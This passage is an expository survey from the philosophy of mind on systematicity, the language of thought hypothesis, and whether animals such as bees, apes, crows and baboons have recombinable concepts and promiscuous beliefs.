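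That method might not involve the parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn have in mind. A device could store a few thousand sentence patterns and fill in the blanks, or use a network whose states have a different kind of structure.

### Who loves whom, in numbers

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) object that Fodor and Pylyshyn assume connectionists do without structured representations, even though several had tried to build them. Paul Smolensky's attempt became the best known. He agreed that networks aren't automatically systematic, and he looked for a way to design systematicity in.

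A network can represent a person as a pattern of activity, which we can write as a vector, a row of numbers. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1). If the network represents the thought that John loves Mary by adding the two vectors, it gets (4, 3). But it also gets (4, 3) for the thought that Mary loves John, so the sum doesn't show who loves whom.

Smolensky also gives each role a vector. The lover might be (1, 1) and the loved one (1, −1). The network multiplies each of the person's two numbers by each of the role's two numbers, which gives four numbers. This operation is called a tensor product.

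| | as lover (1, 1) | as loved one (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **John (1, 2)** | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| **Mary (3, 1)** | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (3, −3, 1, −1) |

To represent John loving Mary, the network adds John-as-lover to Mary-as-loved-one and gets (4, −2, 3, 1). It represents Mary loving John as (4, 2, 3, −1). The two thoughts now have different vectors, and the network can recover who plays which part. To find the lover in (4, −2, 3, 1), it multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover vector, adds the results and halves the sum. The first pair gives (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, giving (1, 2), the vector for John.

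However, none of the four numbers in (4, −2, 3, 1) stands for John. The network can recover his vector from the total, but the total doesn't contain it the way the sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John". Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that John's vector is therefore not actually present, and so can't cause anything. They also argued that Smolensky's method permits systematicity without guaranteeing it. An engineer can wire a network so that it has vectors for both John loving Mary and Mary loving John, but the method also allows a network that has only one of them.

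*Systematicity redux* presents the general challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If they can't explain why thought is systematic, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of network units, they have described how a brain might run a Classical mind but haven't offered an alternative to one.

The complaint about guarantees seems weaker than it first looks, because a Classical system can have gaps too. What matters is how much extra work a gap would take. If a network has vectors for the people and the roles, and one general circuit that multiplies and adds them, someone would have to tamper with it to remove the thought that Mary loves John. That seems about as good an explanation as a grammar with no special restrictions. We can still ask why a network should have such a circuit, and Goodale and Mascarenhas say that connectionist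 explanations of systematicity have so far always relied on strong constraints of this kind. But a Classicist likewise has to say why a mind should have a grammar. (Whether networks without any such circuit can learn to recombine from training alone is a question for experiments.)

### What it takes to grasp a thought

Clapp and Duhau object to an earlier step in the argument. In a later version, Fodor says that because mental representations are compositional, a mind that can grasp the thought that Mary loves John can also grasp the thought that John loves Mary. Clapp and Duhau argue that he uses "grasp" in two senses.

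Fodor concludes that the parts of a thought, and their arrangement, determine what would make it true. Systematicity can support this conclusion only if grasping a thought includes representing what the world would have to be like for it to be true. But the claim that people are systematic is obvious only if grasping requires less, such as recognizing that a thought is well formed. Most people can do no more than that with "The health care bill passed Obama". Clapp and Duhau add that readers accept Fodor's own examples without knowing which John and Mary he means, and so without knowing what would make those thoughts true.

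Fodor could restrict his argument to cases in which people do know. Someone acquainted with both John and Mary knows what it would be for either to love the other, and their ability to think both thoughts still needs explaining. The argument would then support the more modest conclusion that a great many thoughts have meaningful parts, which is enough to count against the list. But he would have to give up the claim that systematicity in the demanding sense is an obvious fact about thought as a whole.

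Clapp and Duhau also argue that the 1988 version makes the systematicity of thought trivial. They read Fodor and Pylyshyn as saying that a speaker's grasp of a language is systematic if, whenever the speaker can recognize a sentence as grammatical, they can also recognize every grammatical reordering of its words. Any creature with an inner language would meet this condition, because it must be competent in the language it thinks in. Even a creature whose inner language was a phrase book of unstructured items would meet it, because an item without parts cannot be reordered.

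This seems less damaging, because we can pick out a creature's thoughts by the situations they represent rather than by their inner grammar. A creature that can represent the square as larger than the triangle, but not the triangle as larger than the square, has a gap in what it can think, whatever its inner language is like. The picture experiment that Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest would test for such a gap.

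### Thinking in maps

In *Thinking with Maps* (2007), Camp uses maps to argue that representations can have recombinable parts without being like sentences. If a cross stands for a well and a square for a church, one map can show the well north of the church, and another can use the same marks to show the church north of the well. The marks' meanings and positions determine what each map represents, so the maps have compositional structure although they contain no verbs.

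Maps are better than sentences for some purposes and worse for others. If a map places the well north of the church and the church north of the inn, it already shows that the well is north of the inn, whereas someone who writes down the first two facts has to infer the third. But an ordinary map cannot show that the well is either north or south of the church without showing which. That would require a special symbol, and the map would start to resemble a language.

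Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, accept that maps may be compositional and conclude that compositionality isn't enough for a language of thought. In a sentence, the name "John" stays the same whether John is the lover or the loved one. But moving the cross on a map changes what the cross itself represents, because its position is part of its content. They also doubt that maps have subjects and predicates. A map can be more or less accurate, but it doesn't seem to have one part that picks out the well and another that describes it.

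An animal with a mental map could therefore have structured beliefs about places, as Carruthers requires, without thinking in anything like sentences. If it could represent the well as north of the church and also the church as north of the well, that would be some evidence that its states have parts, but we still wouldn't know whether those parts were combined as in a map or as in a sentence.

### Six marks of a language of thought

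Since mere structure can't distinguish a language of thought from a map, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for six properties.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts for a thing and each of its features | Someone can delete "pink" from "that is a pink square" and leave "square" intact |
| Role-filler independence | A part stays the same in any role, and a role stays the same whoever fills it | John as lover and John as loved one |
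| Predicate–argument structure | One part says something about what another part picks out, so the whole is true or false | "John smokes" |
| Logical operators | Parts that work like "not", "and", "or" and "if" | Inferring B from "A or B" and "not A" |
| Inferential promiscuity | Readiness for use in inference, automatically and without help from a spoken language | Drawing a conclusion without deliberately reasoning it out |
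| Abstract content | Representing a category without its sensory details | "Bottle", with no particular shape or colour |

They don't treat any of the six properties as strictly necessary. They claim that the properties tend to occur together, so finding some of them makes the others more likely, and that different species, or different systems in one mind, may have languages of thought with only some of the six. They also accept that people do some of their thinking in other formats, such as images and maps.

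Some of the evidence for compositional structure comes from object files, the temporary records that the visual system keeps of the objects it is tracking. When people briefly hold several objects in mind, they sometimes transfer a feature from one to another, misremembering which of two books was open, for example. The features also tend to fade from memory one at a time. We would expect both results if each feature has its own part in the record, but not if the record is like a photograph, in which a square's colour and shape belong to the same patch. The experiments could have come out the other way, since earlier research had suggested that memory stores each object as a unit, with additional features taking up no extra capacity.

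Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery object, in a commentary published with the article, that allowing for other formats undermines the article's argument. A language of thought would probably produce the six properties, but if other formats can produce them too, finding them doesn't show which format is responsible. They note that no more than four of the six appear together in any one area of cognition the article covers. They also say that the outputs of BERT, an early language model, display at least role-filler independence and predicate–argument structure, so an ordinary neural network can produce part of the cluster. A cluster is still better evidence than a single property, but how much better depends on how often other formats produce the same cluster, which nobody has estimated well.

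In his own commentary, Block argues that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues have mistaken sentence-like structure in memory for structure in perception. When two separated lights flicker alternately at the right rate, people see a single light moving between them, and the further apart the lights are, the longer the interval has to be. Block takes this as a sign that perception represents distance in an analogue, picture-like way. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that the object files people hold in memory are the same ones that produce apparent motion. They add that even if Block is right about perception, their hypothesis would still hold for the visual memories that he describes as largely sentence-like.

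Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that human thinking is less tidy than the profile predicts. In one experiment, people had to learn to sort scenes by who was acting and who was acted on, and about 40% failed to find the rule in the time allowed. Those who found it did better with more typical agents, which is unexpected if the role of agent is independent of who fills it. Children under five have great trouble with categories that depend on simple logical rules, and adults find "one or the other but not both" surprisingly hard.

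The defence is that people whose thoughts have logical parts can still reason badly, because their memory is limited or because of how their minds store and retrieve beliefs. That may be true, but almost any failure could be explained this way, so the defence is more convincing when it leads to a prediction. In one kind of task, a child chooses between a container that must hold a prize and a pair of containers of which only one does. Three-year-olds choose the certain prize only about half the time, and the psychologist Susan Carey takes this to mean that they imagine a single possibility and treat it as fact. If the problem is memory, an easier version of the task should help. Alderete and Xu let three-year-olds see into two gumball machines, one that had to deliver the colour they wanted and one that only might, and the children chose correctly about 90% of the time. Memory seems to have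 been part of the problem, though a child might make the same choice just by preferring the machine with the larger share of the right colour, which requires no part of thought that means "or".

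## Do animals meet the generality constraint?

A honeybee scouting for a new home inspects hollow trees and reports their locations to her colony, but she probably never considers how far one hollow is from another. Carruthers concedes this, and Evans's constraint seems to rule out such a gap. Under the constraint, a bee that can represent hollow A as 200 metres north of the hive, and can also represent hollow B, should be able to represent A as 200 metres north of B.

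Suppose the bee knows five places: the hive, a patch of nectar, a patch of pollen and two hollows. There are 5 × 4 = 20 possible thoughts that locate one of these places relative to another. Only eight involve the hive, four that locate another place relative to it and four that locate it relative to another place. If every such thought a bee has involves the hive, it never has the other 12.

Carruthers replies that never having a thought is different from being unable to have it. Our own beliefs imply that mountains are harder to eat than rocks, since we could at least pound a rock to powder and try to swallow it, but people have no reason to think this except as a philosophical example. If bees have mental maps, the relation between the two hollows is implicit in the map, and the bees may have no interest in it. If they have only separate vectors from the hive, they may lack the means to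 work the relation out. Carruthers says this would limit how bees acquire beliefs but wouldn't show that their beliefs lack parts.

Carruthers is right that someone can have a thought without being able to work out whether it is true. A child who can't do long division can still wonder whether 1,001 is divisible by 7. But the child can do this because someone asks the question or because the child comes up with it unprompted. A bee with only vectors from the hive would need some comparable way of arriving at the thought about the two hollows, and Carruthers doesn't supply one.

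In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Camp argues that being unable to think a thought differs from having no reason to think it only if the animal could do something with the thought. People have no reason to compare the edibility of rocks and mountains, but if one arose, they could use the comparison in an argument or a joke. If a bee could never have a use for the thought about the two hollows, it's hard to say how a bee that never bothers to think it would differ from one that can't.

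Some of the 12 pairs do have uses. Carruthers suggests that a forager who finds her nectar patch nearly empty might fly straight to a nearby pollen patch. Menzel, Kirbach and colleagues tested something close to this with bees that had learned one feeding place and then followed a dance for another. Some bees took new shortcuts between the two places, in both directions. Neither end of these flights is the hive, so they are evidence for two of the supposedly missing thoughts. In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) took bees that had followed a dance and released them at other locations. The dance gives the food's direction from the hive, but the bees searched towards the food's actual location from where they were released.

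Not everyone accepts that bees work out such relations from a map. *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues 2014), a letter by thirteen researchers, disputes an earlier claim of this kind. Dhein (2023) traces the long disagreement to differences in what the two camps want to explain and what they count as evidence. The leaders of the camps, Rüdiger Wehner and Randolf Menzel, agreed in 1990 that neither ants nor honeybees have such maps. But Evans's constraint doesn't require a map, since a bee that combines vectors to get from one feeding place to the other has also related the two places.

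No one has tested whether a scout bee will fly directly between two hollows she knows. An experimenter could wait until she was at one, block its entrance, and see whether she flew directly to the other. Unless she did, our only evidence would be her feeding flights.

### Food in the middle of a lake

James Gould and Carol Gould reported an experiment in which bees seemed to consider and reject an odd thought. An assistant put sugar water on a boat in the middle of a small lake, and bees that found it danced to advertise it when they returned to the hive. According to the encyclopedia article *Bee learning and communication*, Gould claimed that other bees refused to go, though they often flew over the lake to reach pollen on the far side.

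There are two ways to explain why no bees turned up at the boat. On one reading, the bees understood that the dance signalled food in the middle of a lake and rejected this as absurd. They would then have thought of food in a place where they had never found it, without believing it was there, which would be impressive evidence for recombination. On the other reading, the bees never understood the message. Perhaps their memory of the landscape holds no places on open water where food could be, so the dance produced no thought at all, and the experiment had found a combination that bees can't make.

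Tautz, Zhang and colleagues (2004), in *Honeybee Odometry*, repeated the essentials at Lake Burley Griffin in Canberra, mainly to find out how bees measure distance. They trained about 20 marked bees to drink unscented sugar water from a feeder and moved it away from the hive in steps: 190 metres over land, 240 metres over water and 150 metres across an island. They carried the feeder over the water in a bright yellow dinghy, which the bees had already encountered on land. A second route of the same length ran entirely over land.

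The marked bees followed the feeder across the lake without trouble and kept dancing vigorously for it. Some unmarked bees had come before the feeder was on the water, but very few came while it was there. Unmarked bees came again once it reached the island, and on the land route they came to every position.

Tautz and colleagues discuss four explanations. The first concerns how a bee measures distance, which depends on how much the scene below seems to move as she flies. Water has little visible texture, so each extra metre over it lengthened the waggle in the dance by only about half a millisecond, compared with about two milliseconds over land. A follower who misread the waggle by 50 milliseconds would search for the food about 25 metres from the right spot over land, but about 90 metres from it over water. The team doubted this explanation because the boat was large and conspicuous, and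 was the only object on the water.

Experienced foragers sometimes help newcomers by buzzing around an unscented feeder, but the team saw none of this at the boat. The newcomers might also have flown at a different height from the trained bees, which would have changed how far the scene seemed to move and sent them to the wrong place. The fourth explanation, Gould's, is that bees know where the lake is and ignore dances for places where food is unlikely.

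Newcomers were already searching along the shore of the island shortly before the boat got there, so at least some had crossed the water. This fits badly with the idea that the bees dismissed the dances. These newcomers may have missed the boat on the way, or been unwilling to search for food anywhere but on land.

Watching the bees that follow a dance can show whether they refuse it or fail to find the food. *Bee learning and communication* reports that nobody watched them inside the hive during Gould's experiment, and Tautz's team filmed the dancers but counted newcomers at the feeder. For *Honeybees do not reject dances for 'implausible' locations* (2008), Wray, Klein and colleagues repeated the lake experiment and found no evidence that followers refused to respond.

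This removes the main evidence that bees weigh up a strange report and reject it, as well as the evidence that they can't understand one. Tautz's shortage of newcomers still needs explaining, but difficulty finding the boat would explain it without implying anything about what bees can think. Wray's result also doesn't show that bees can think of nectar as being *on a lake*. A follower could fly in the direction and for the distance the dance indicates without representing what lies below.

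Researchers could find out whether she does represent it. Wang, Chen and Menzel (2025) released dance followers both in an area with a gravel road like one the dancer had flown along and in plain grassland. They conclude that followers expect to meet landscape features along the route a dance describes. A similar experiment at the edge of a lake might show whether a follower expects water.

### Thinking of what isn't there

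If the bees at the lake had really rejected the dance, they would have had a thought about nectar on the water with neither in front of them. But another bee's dance would have prompted that thought, so the thought wouldn't have shown stimulus-independence, which Camp requires for having concepts in the full sense.

To see why, suppose an ape has the concepts of a stick, a grape and a tube. It thinks that a grape is in the tube when it sees one there, and that a stick is in the tube when it sees one there. It uses the same concept of the tube in both thoughts, so it recombines its concepts. But if this were all it could do, what it saw would determine which concepts it combined, and it could never think of the stick as being in the tube while the stick was lying on the floor.

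Camp distinguishes three grades of concept, each of which includes the abilities of the one before.

| Grade | What the thinker can do | What the ape would do |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered recombination | Use the same abilities in different thoughts as circumstances prompt them | Notice a grape in the tube, and later a stick |
| Self-generated recombination | Form a new combination that nothing present corresponds to | Think of putting the stick in the tube to get the grape |
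| Recombination with reflection | Also ask whether a thought is true and what reasons support it | Ask whether the stick is really long enough, and how it could tell |

Language helps with reflection, which is where this scheme accommodates the views of philosophers like McDowell. But Camp doesn't think an animal needs language to generate its own combinations. It can do so by working out how to get something it wants. This gives it a use for thoughts about what isn't there, because choosing a means involves representing a state of affairs that the animal hasn't yet brought about.

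Some of the best evidence comes from apes. For *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get fruit from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from several tools, and moved the ape to another room for an hour. The apes took suitable tools with them and brought them back more often than expected by chance. One ape of each species did so even after a 14-hour overnight delay.

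An ape might carry the tool only because it has come to like an object associated with fruit. To test this, Mulcahy and Call ran a version with no apparatus, in which apes got a reward for bringing the tool back. These apes brought it less often. So the apes that saved tools in the original version probably had the apparatus in mind, and it is hard to see what in the other room could have prompted the thought of using the stick on it.

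New Caledonian crows provide similar evidence. In 2002 a captive crow called Betty became famous for bending straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later saw wild crows of her species bending twigs as they made tools, so she may have been adapting a natural routine. A later experiment is harder to explain this way. Romana Gruber and colleagues (2019) gave crows problems in which they had to use one tool to get another, then use that to get food. The crows couldn't see one stage from the next, and they had to ignore a useless tool or apparatus. They solved the problems, which suggests they kept in mind which tools were where and what each was for.

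The bumblebees that rolled a ball towards a flower they could no longer see may, like the apes and crows, have had thoughts that didn't depend on a stimulus, if they meant to climb on the ball. All these animals were hungry or eager for something sweet, so someone could object that their bodies prompted their thoughts. But hunger might explain why the ape thinks about food, and not why it thinks of this stick in that apparatus. If any bodily cause were enough to make a thought dependent on a stimulus, much of what people think would be dependent too, since they also plan lunch when they are hungry.

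Quilty-Dunn's disagreement with this requirement is partly about what "concept" means, but Camp's grades are useful whichever meaning one adopts. An animal that recombines only when prompted can meet Evans's constraint only for the combinations its circumstances present. To think that a is G when a is not G and nothing suggests that it is, the animal has to generate the combination itself.

### Which baboon threatened which

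Female baboons inherit their rank. Every female in the highest-ranking family outranks every female in the next, and females are also ranked within each family. Thore Bergman, Dorothy Cheney, Robert Seyfarth and a colleague used this ranking in *Hierarchical Classification by Rank and Kinship in Baboons* (2003) to test whether wild baboons keep track of both who is related to whom and who outranks whom.

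Suppose four female baboons rank in the order A1, A2, B1, B2, where the As belong to one family and the Bs to a lower-ranking one. Normally, A2 might threaten B1, and B1 would scream. The researchers used a hidden loudspeaker to play recordings of one female's threat followed by another's scream. If B1 threatened and A2 screamed, this would suggest that the lower family had overthrown the higher one, whereas if A2 threatened and A1 screamed, it would suggest only that two relatives had changed places. Baboons responded more strongly to apparent reversals between families than to those within one.

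With these four females there are 12 possible sequences of one threatening another. Six fit the ranks, two reverse the order within a family and four reverse it between families. A baboon that had only stored the six familiar sequences would find the other six equally unfamiliar, so it would have no reason to respond more to some of them than to others. To respond as they did, baboons seem to need information about each caller's identity, rank and family, and about who was threatening whom. The same female can also appear in either role, as Evans's constraint would lead us to expect.

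Alternatively, reversals within families may happen often enough to be less surprising, in which case baboons would be responding to how rare a sequence is. But to judge how rare a reversal is for a pair they have never heard reverse, they would still need to know that the two females come from different families.

Cheney and Seyfarth took results like these as evidence that baboons have something like a language of thought. Camp disagreed in *A Language of Baboon Thought?* (2009), arguing that baboons might use something closer to a family tree. A female's position in a ranked tree shows both her family and her rank, much as a position on a map shows both direction and distance. The tree's parts recombine freely, since any baboon can go in any position, but it can represent only the kinds of relation it was designed for, and not, for example, that A1 is asleep or that B2 likes figs.

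The experiment can't show whether baboons also have those thoughts in some other form, because it tests only rank and kinship. Any recombination it shows is also triggered, since the baboons would be thinking that B1 has threatened A2 in response to what they hear. To show self-generated recombination, a baboon would have to do something like anticipate such a reversal and act to prevent it before hearing a sound.

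### Twenty is fewer than twenty-two

Beck's argument that estimates of quantity violate the constraint applies to animals as well as people. Pigeons and monkeys also follow Weber's law, which means they compare quantities by ratio. The larger the quantities, the more they have to differ before the animals can reliably tell which is greater.

Suppose an animal can tell two groups of seeds apart only if the smaller has at most 80% as many as the larger. (Real animals don't have such a sharp cut-off, but become gradually less accurate as the groups get closer in size.) The animal encounters groups of 10, 20, 22 and 40 seeds.

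| Comparison | Smaller ÷ larger | Can the animal tell which is fewer? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 10 and 22 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 10 and 40 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 20 and 40 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 22 and 40 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 20 and 22 | 0.91 | No |

The animal can represent 10 as fewer than 20 and 20 as fewer than 40, so it can put 20 on either side of "fewer than". It can do the same with 22, yet apparently it can't represent 20 as fewer than 22. Beck concludes that these states don't have conceptual content.

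A defender of animal concepts might say that the animal *can* think that 20 is fewer than 22 but can't tell whether it is true, just as people can think that the number of stars is even without being able to find out. Beck's best answer appeals to how the animal seems to represent quantity. It is as if the animal dropped a scoop of sand into a jar for each seed and compared the levels, but the size of its scoop varied from one count to the next. Counts of 20 and 22 would often produce the same level, and the jar would have no label to show which number the level stood for. On this account, the animal's difficulty comes from the representation itself and better memory or attention wouldn't remove it, whereas people thinking about the stars have a clear thought and lack only the evidence.

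Another reply is that the animal has one concept of roughly 21 instead of separate concepts of 20 and 22, so there are no two concepts that fail to combine. This can't be quite right. Our animal can't tell 20 from 22 or 22 from 26, so by this reasoning 20 and 22 share a concept, as do 22 and 26, and therefore 20 and 26 share one too. But the animal can tell 20 from 26, because 20 is only 77% of 26. A better reply is that the animal has blurred, overlapping concepts of quantity, and that comparing two that overlap heavily doesn't amount to a definite thought. That may rescue the constraint, though it makes the concepts quite unlike the words "twenty" and "twenty-two".

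*Architecture of Higher Thought* (2020) points out that the number system isn't tied to any one sense and so isn't part of a particular perceptual system. Its states therefore also can't be dismissed as mere perceptions, which nobody expected to recombine. Beck concludes from his argument that states without conceptual content occur in cognition as well as perception.

Pigeons may still have concepts of other things, as people do. But the argument counts against inferring that a state consists of recombinable concepts just because it guides intelligent choices. This matters for anyone who wants to credit an animal with concepts on the basis of one clever performance.

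### Concepts that never meet

Gaps can also come from the way a mind is divided. Daniel Weiskopf argues in *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* that a mind made entirely of specialised modules could not satisfy the constraint. Each module works on its own kind of information, so a concept in one module cannot combine with one found only in another.

The number of missing thoughts grows quickly as modules are added. Suppose a mind has ten modules, each with concepts of ten things and ten properties that no other module has. If all 100 concepts of things could combine with all 100 concepts of properties, the mind could form 100 × 100 = 10,000 thoughts. But each module can form only 10 × 10 = 100, so the whole mind can form 1,000, a tenth of the total.

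A further module could combine concepts from all the others, but a module that accepts every kind of concept looks much like the general-purpose thinking system that the theory was meant to replace. Carruthers, who defends a modular view of both human and animal minds, holds that language combines the concepts in humans. This explanation isn't available for bees, which lack language, and Weiskopf doubts that it works even for humans.

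Aguilera Dreyse applies the problem to honeybees. Carruthers holds that bees use one navigation module inside the hive, where they rely on gravity and smell, and another outside, where they rely on the sun and what they can see. Aguilera supposes that the outdoor module has a concept of blue and the indoor one a concept of the smell of wax. When outside the hive, a bee could then think that the hive is blue but not that it smells of wax, and when inside, the reverse would hold.

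Aguilera doubts that such a bee has a single concept of the hive. Its two representations present the hive in different ways and play different roles in guiding its behavior. People can also think of one thing in two ways, as with water and H₂O, but they can connect the two, and he thinks language helps them do so. If nothing connects the bee's two representations, he says, we have little reason to call them uses of one concept.

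His second example is about colours. A flower module can represent green, yellow and red, while the outdoor navigation module can represent only green and yellow, so the bee can think that the hive is green or that it is yellow, but not that it is red. Carruthers's weak version of the constraint allows this, since "hive" combines with something else and so does "yellow". Aguilera replies that a module with a few combinations wired in from birth would also satisfy the weak version, though it would have no way to use a concept outside its fixed role. He adds that the bee's abilities to think of a flower as yellow and to think of the hive as yellow belong to different modules. For Evans, both thoughts should use the same ability.

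This is a good objection to the weak version, because a creature could satisfy that version without having the single reusable ability that the constraint was meant to test for. The objection is less convincing about bees. Aguilera says his colour example is fictional, and nobody has shown that bees' concepts divide up that way. The waggle dance is also a problem for his objection, because the dancer converts a direction she found by the sun into an angle she judges by gravity, and her followers convert it back when they fly out. So information passes between the system for moving about inside the hive and the one for finding places outside it.

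Perhaps only direction and distance pass between the two modules. An innate mechanism could convert one angle into another without giving the bee a unified concept of the hive or letting it connect the hive's colour with its smell. Researchers could test for that connection by giving bees a reason to use a smell learned inside the hive to pick out a colour outside, when the bees had never encountered the two together. Success would suggest that the modules share more than a code for directions.

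Aguilera suggests that minds might connect their separate modules by representing their own representations, an ability that may be confined to a few animals, such as some primates. But this ability may not be necessary. The apes that saved tools had to connect an object in one room with its use in another, and nothing in the experiment required them to think about their own thoughts. A defender of modules could attribute their success to a single tool-use module. But if a module is defined to include whatever an animal can combine, no success could count against the modular view, so its defenders need an independent way to tell where one module ends and another begins.

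## Inferential promiscuity: beliefs that can combine with any others

If a bee couldn't combine what she knows about smells with what she knows about colours, some of her information would be cut off from the rest. People have some information that is cut off in this way, and much of it concerns their own language. Skidelsky (2007) gives two English examples in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*. Nobody takes "he" to be Bill in "He thinks Bill is a nice guy", but "he" could well be Bill in "The woman he married thinks Bill is a nice guy". English speakers interpret both sentences correctly, but few could state the rule they are following.

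Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argued that such a rule is not among a speaker's beliefs, even if her mind stores it. Suppose her mind stores a rule r, and she reads some linguistics and comes to believe that if r holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't combine the two to conclude that he is mistaken, though she probably would if she *believed* r, even wrongly.

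Stich calls the stored rule a subdoxastic state, from the Greek word for belief. It carries information and helps to produce beliefs, such as her belief that a sentence is grammatical, but it is not itself a belief. He suspects that speakers don't store their grammar as a list of rules, but his argument requires only some stored information that behaves like r. Waights Hickman, however, argues in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding* that speakers have rationally accessible knowledge of facts and principles about meaning. Even if that is right, their knowledge of grammar could still be as isolated as Stich says.

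### Two marks of belief

Stich thinks the stored rule lacks two marks of belief. One is access to consciousness. When asked about something they believe, normal adults can become aware of the belief, and they will generally state it unless they have a reason to hide it. The other is inferential integration. Stich calls beliefs inferentially promiscuous because, given suitable further beliefs, "almost any belief can play a role in the inference to any other". He doesn't claim that people draw every conclusion open to them, or that all their inferences are valid.

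A state can be isolated from beliefs that might lead to it as well as from beliefs it might lead to. Bela Julesz showed people two patterns of random dots, one to each eye. The patterns were identical except that he had shifted a section of one sideways, and people saw that section as in front of the rest or behind it. Something in the visual system must register the shift, and Stich supposes that it does so by representing a dot as slightly nearer the nose on the left retina than on the right. This state can lead to beliefs about depth and perhaps to a few others about what the person sees, but probably no belief can lead to it. By contrast, a person could acquire a belief about the dot's position by reading an instrument or trusting a friend. If she had bet the friend five pounds on the reading, she could then infer that the friend owed her the money.

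Another of Stich's examples comes from E. H. Hess, who showed men two photographs of the same young woman, with her pupils enlarged in one. The men found that photograph more attractive but generally couldn't say how the two differed. At least some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked, so this is a less clear case of information that people can't access. Stich relies instead on what the men could infer. A man who also knew that the earlobes were larger in that photograph would be unlikely to conclude that several features were larger. Stich thinks that asking about the pupils would give the man a new belief, whereas asking someone for her mother's maiden name brings back a belief she already had.

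### Are retinal stimulations beliefs?

Gilbert Harman's account in *Thought* (1973) is incompatible with the boundary that Stich draws. People use cues such as texture and the overlap of one surface with another to judge distance. Harman calls this inference and traces it back to the stimulation of the retina. He also holds that if a perceiver uses something in inference as one uses beliefs, there is some reason to say that he believes it, and by this reasoning retinal stimulations are beliefs.

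Stich agrees that perception may well involve inference, but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He also asks what the stimulations would be beliefs *about*. Harman accepts that most people know nothing about their retinal nerves, so he can't say they believe their nerves are active in a certain pattern. He suggests it may be impossible to put into words what the stimulations represent. Stich's simpler explanation is that we hesitate to credit people with these beliefs because they could neither report them nor use them in most of their reasoning.

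Stich's explanation is better, and it shows that the dispute isn't only about the word "belief". If we used the word as Harman does, we would need another word for the states that people can report and reason from.

### The rat and the man

Evans (1981), in *Reply*, made a similar distinction by comparing a rat with a man. As Wright (1986) describes the example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, the rat has become ill after eating something and now avoids it, so we might casually say it believes the stuff is poisonous. A man with this belief may avoid the stuff too, but what he does depends on what else he wants and believes.

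| He wants | He also believes | So he |
|---|---|---|
| To stay well | The stuff is in this jar | Leaves the jar alone |
| To protect his family | They cook with what is in the jar | Throws the jar away |
| To protect his family | They never touch the jar, but disease-carrying rats do | Leaves the jar open |
| To be rid of his brother | His brother eats from the jar | Says nothing |
| To get out of an obligation | A small dose will make him ill without killing him | Takes a little |
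| To survive a future poisoning | Small daily doses will build up his resistance | Takes a little every day |

His belief that the stuff is poisonous is the same in every row. The two rows about his family also share a desire, but he does opposite things with the jar because his other belief is different. He can also draw conclusions that have nothing to do with what he wants. If he remembers the grocer swearing that the stuff was harmless, he can conclude that the grocer was mistaken or lying.

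Evans's rat wants only to avoid distress, and it can use its information only by avoiding the food. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous therefore adds nothing to saying that the food once made it ill and that it now stays away. Wright suggests that we might change our minds if the rat carried some of the food to an aggressor's feeding place, or kept its young from eating it.

John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, seems to serve very few projects. Wright answers that what people do with such knowledge still depends on what else they want and believe. Someone who knows how the novel ends may tell a friend, lie about it or keep quiet to avoid spoiling it. A belief can therefore be promiscuous even if it is not very useful.

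But in this comparison Evans confuses how many desires a believer has with how freely its belief combines with others. A man who wanted only to stay well would also just avoid the poison most of the time, and he would still believe that it was poisonous. A fairer comparison would keep the animal's desire the same and vary what else it knows. Dickinson's lever-pressing rats do rather well on this test because they connected what they knew about a food with what they knew about the action that produced it, which Evans's rat never does.

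### A belief, a mind or a format

Promiscuity can be a property of a particular belief, a whole mind or a format for storing information. The man's belief about the poison is promiscuous if it can combine with most of his other beliefs. His mind is promiscuous if most of his beliefs can do this, even if a few are isolated. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues include promiscuity in their profile of a language of thought, where it describes a format that makes information ready for use in inference.

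A suitable format doesn't guarantee that information will combine. Two offices could keep all their records in plain English and never share them. A speaker's mind could likewise store the rule r in the same inner language as her beliefs and never bring them together. So the fact that two pieces of information fail to combine doesn't show that they are in different formats. Inference also doesn't require sentences. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne gives the example of picturing a Klee painting and a kitchen to work out whether the painting will fit between the fridge and the oven.

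### Supposing isn't believing

Suppositions can enter inference as freely as beliefs. A detective might assume, for the sake of argument, that the gardener is guilty. She can combine this with what she knows about the trains and conclude that he must have caught the 5.15, just as she could if she believed he was guilty. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker in which someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you talk as if it were to keep the conversation going.

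Promiscuity therefore isn't sufficient for belief, but we might distinguish beliefs from suppositions by how they respond to evidence. If the detective learns that the gardener was abroad, she should stop believing that he is guilty, but she can go on supposing it to see what would have followed. Helton argues in *The Revisability View of Belief* that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it rationally when strong evidence goes against it. She mentions promiscuity as a possible further requirement. Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, similarly argues that a minimum of rationality distinguishes belief from imagination and acceptance. Beliefs and suppositions also affect action differently, since the detective won't arrest the gardener merely because she has supposed that he did it.

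This doesn't count against Stich, who was only trying to distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states. But it does mean we can't show that a creature has beliefs just by showing that some of its states combine freely.

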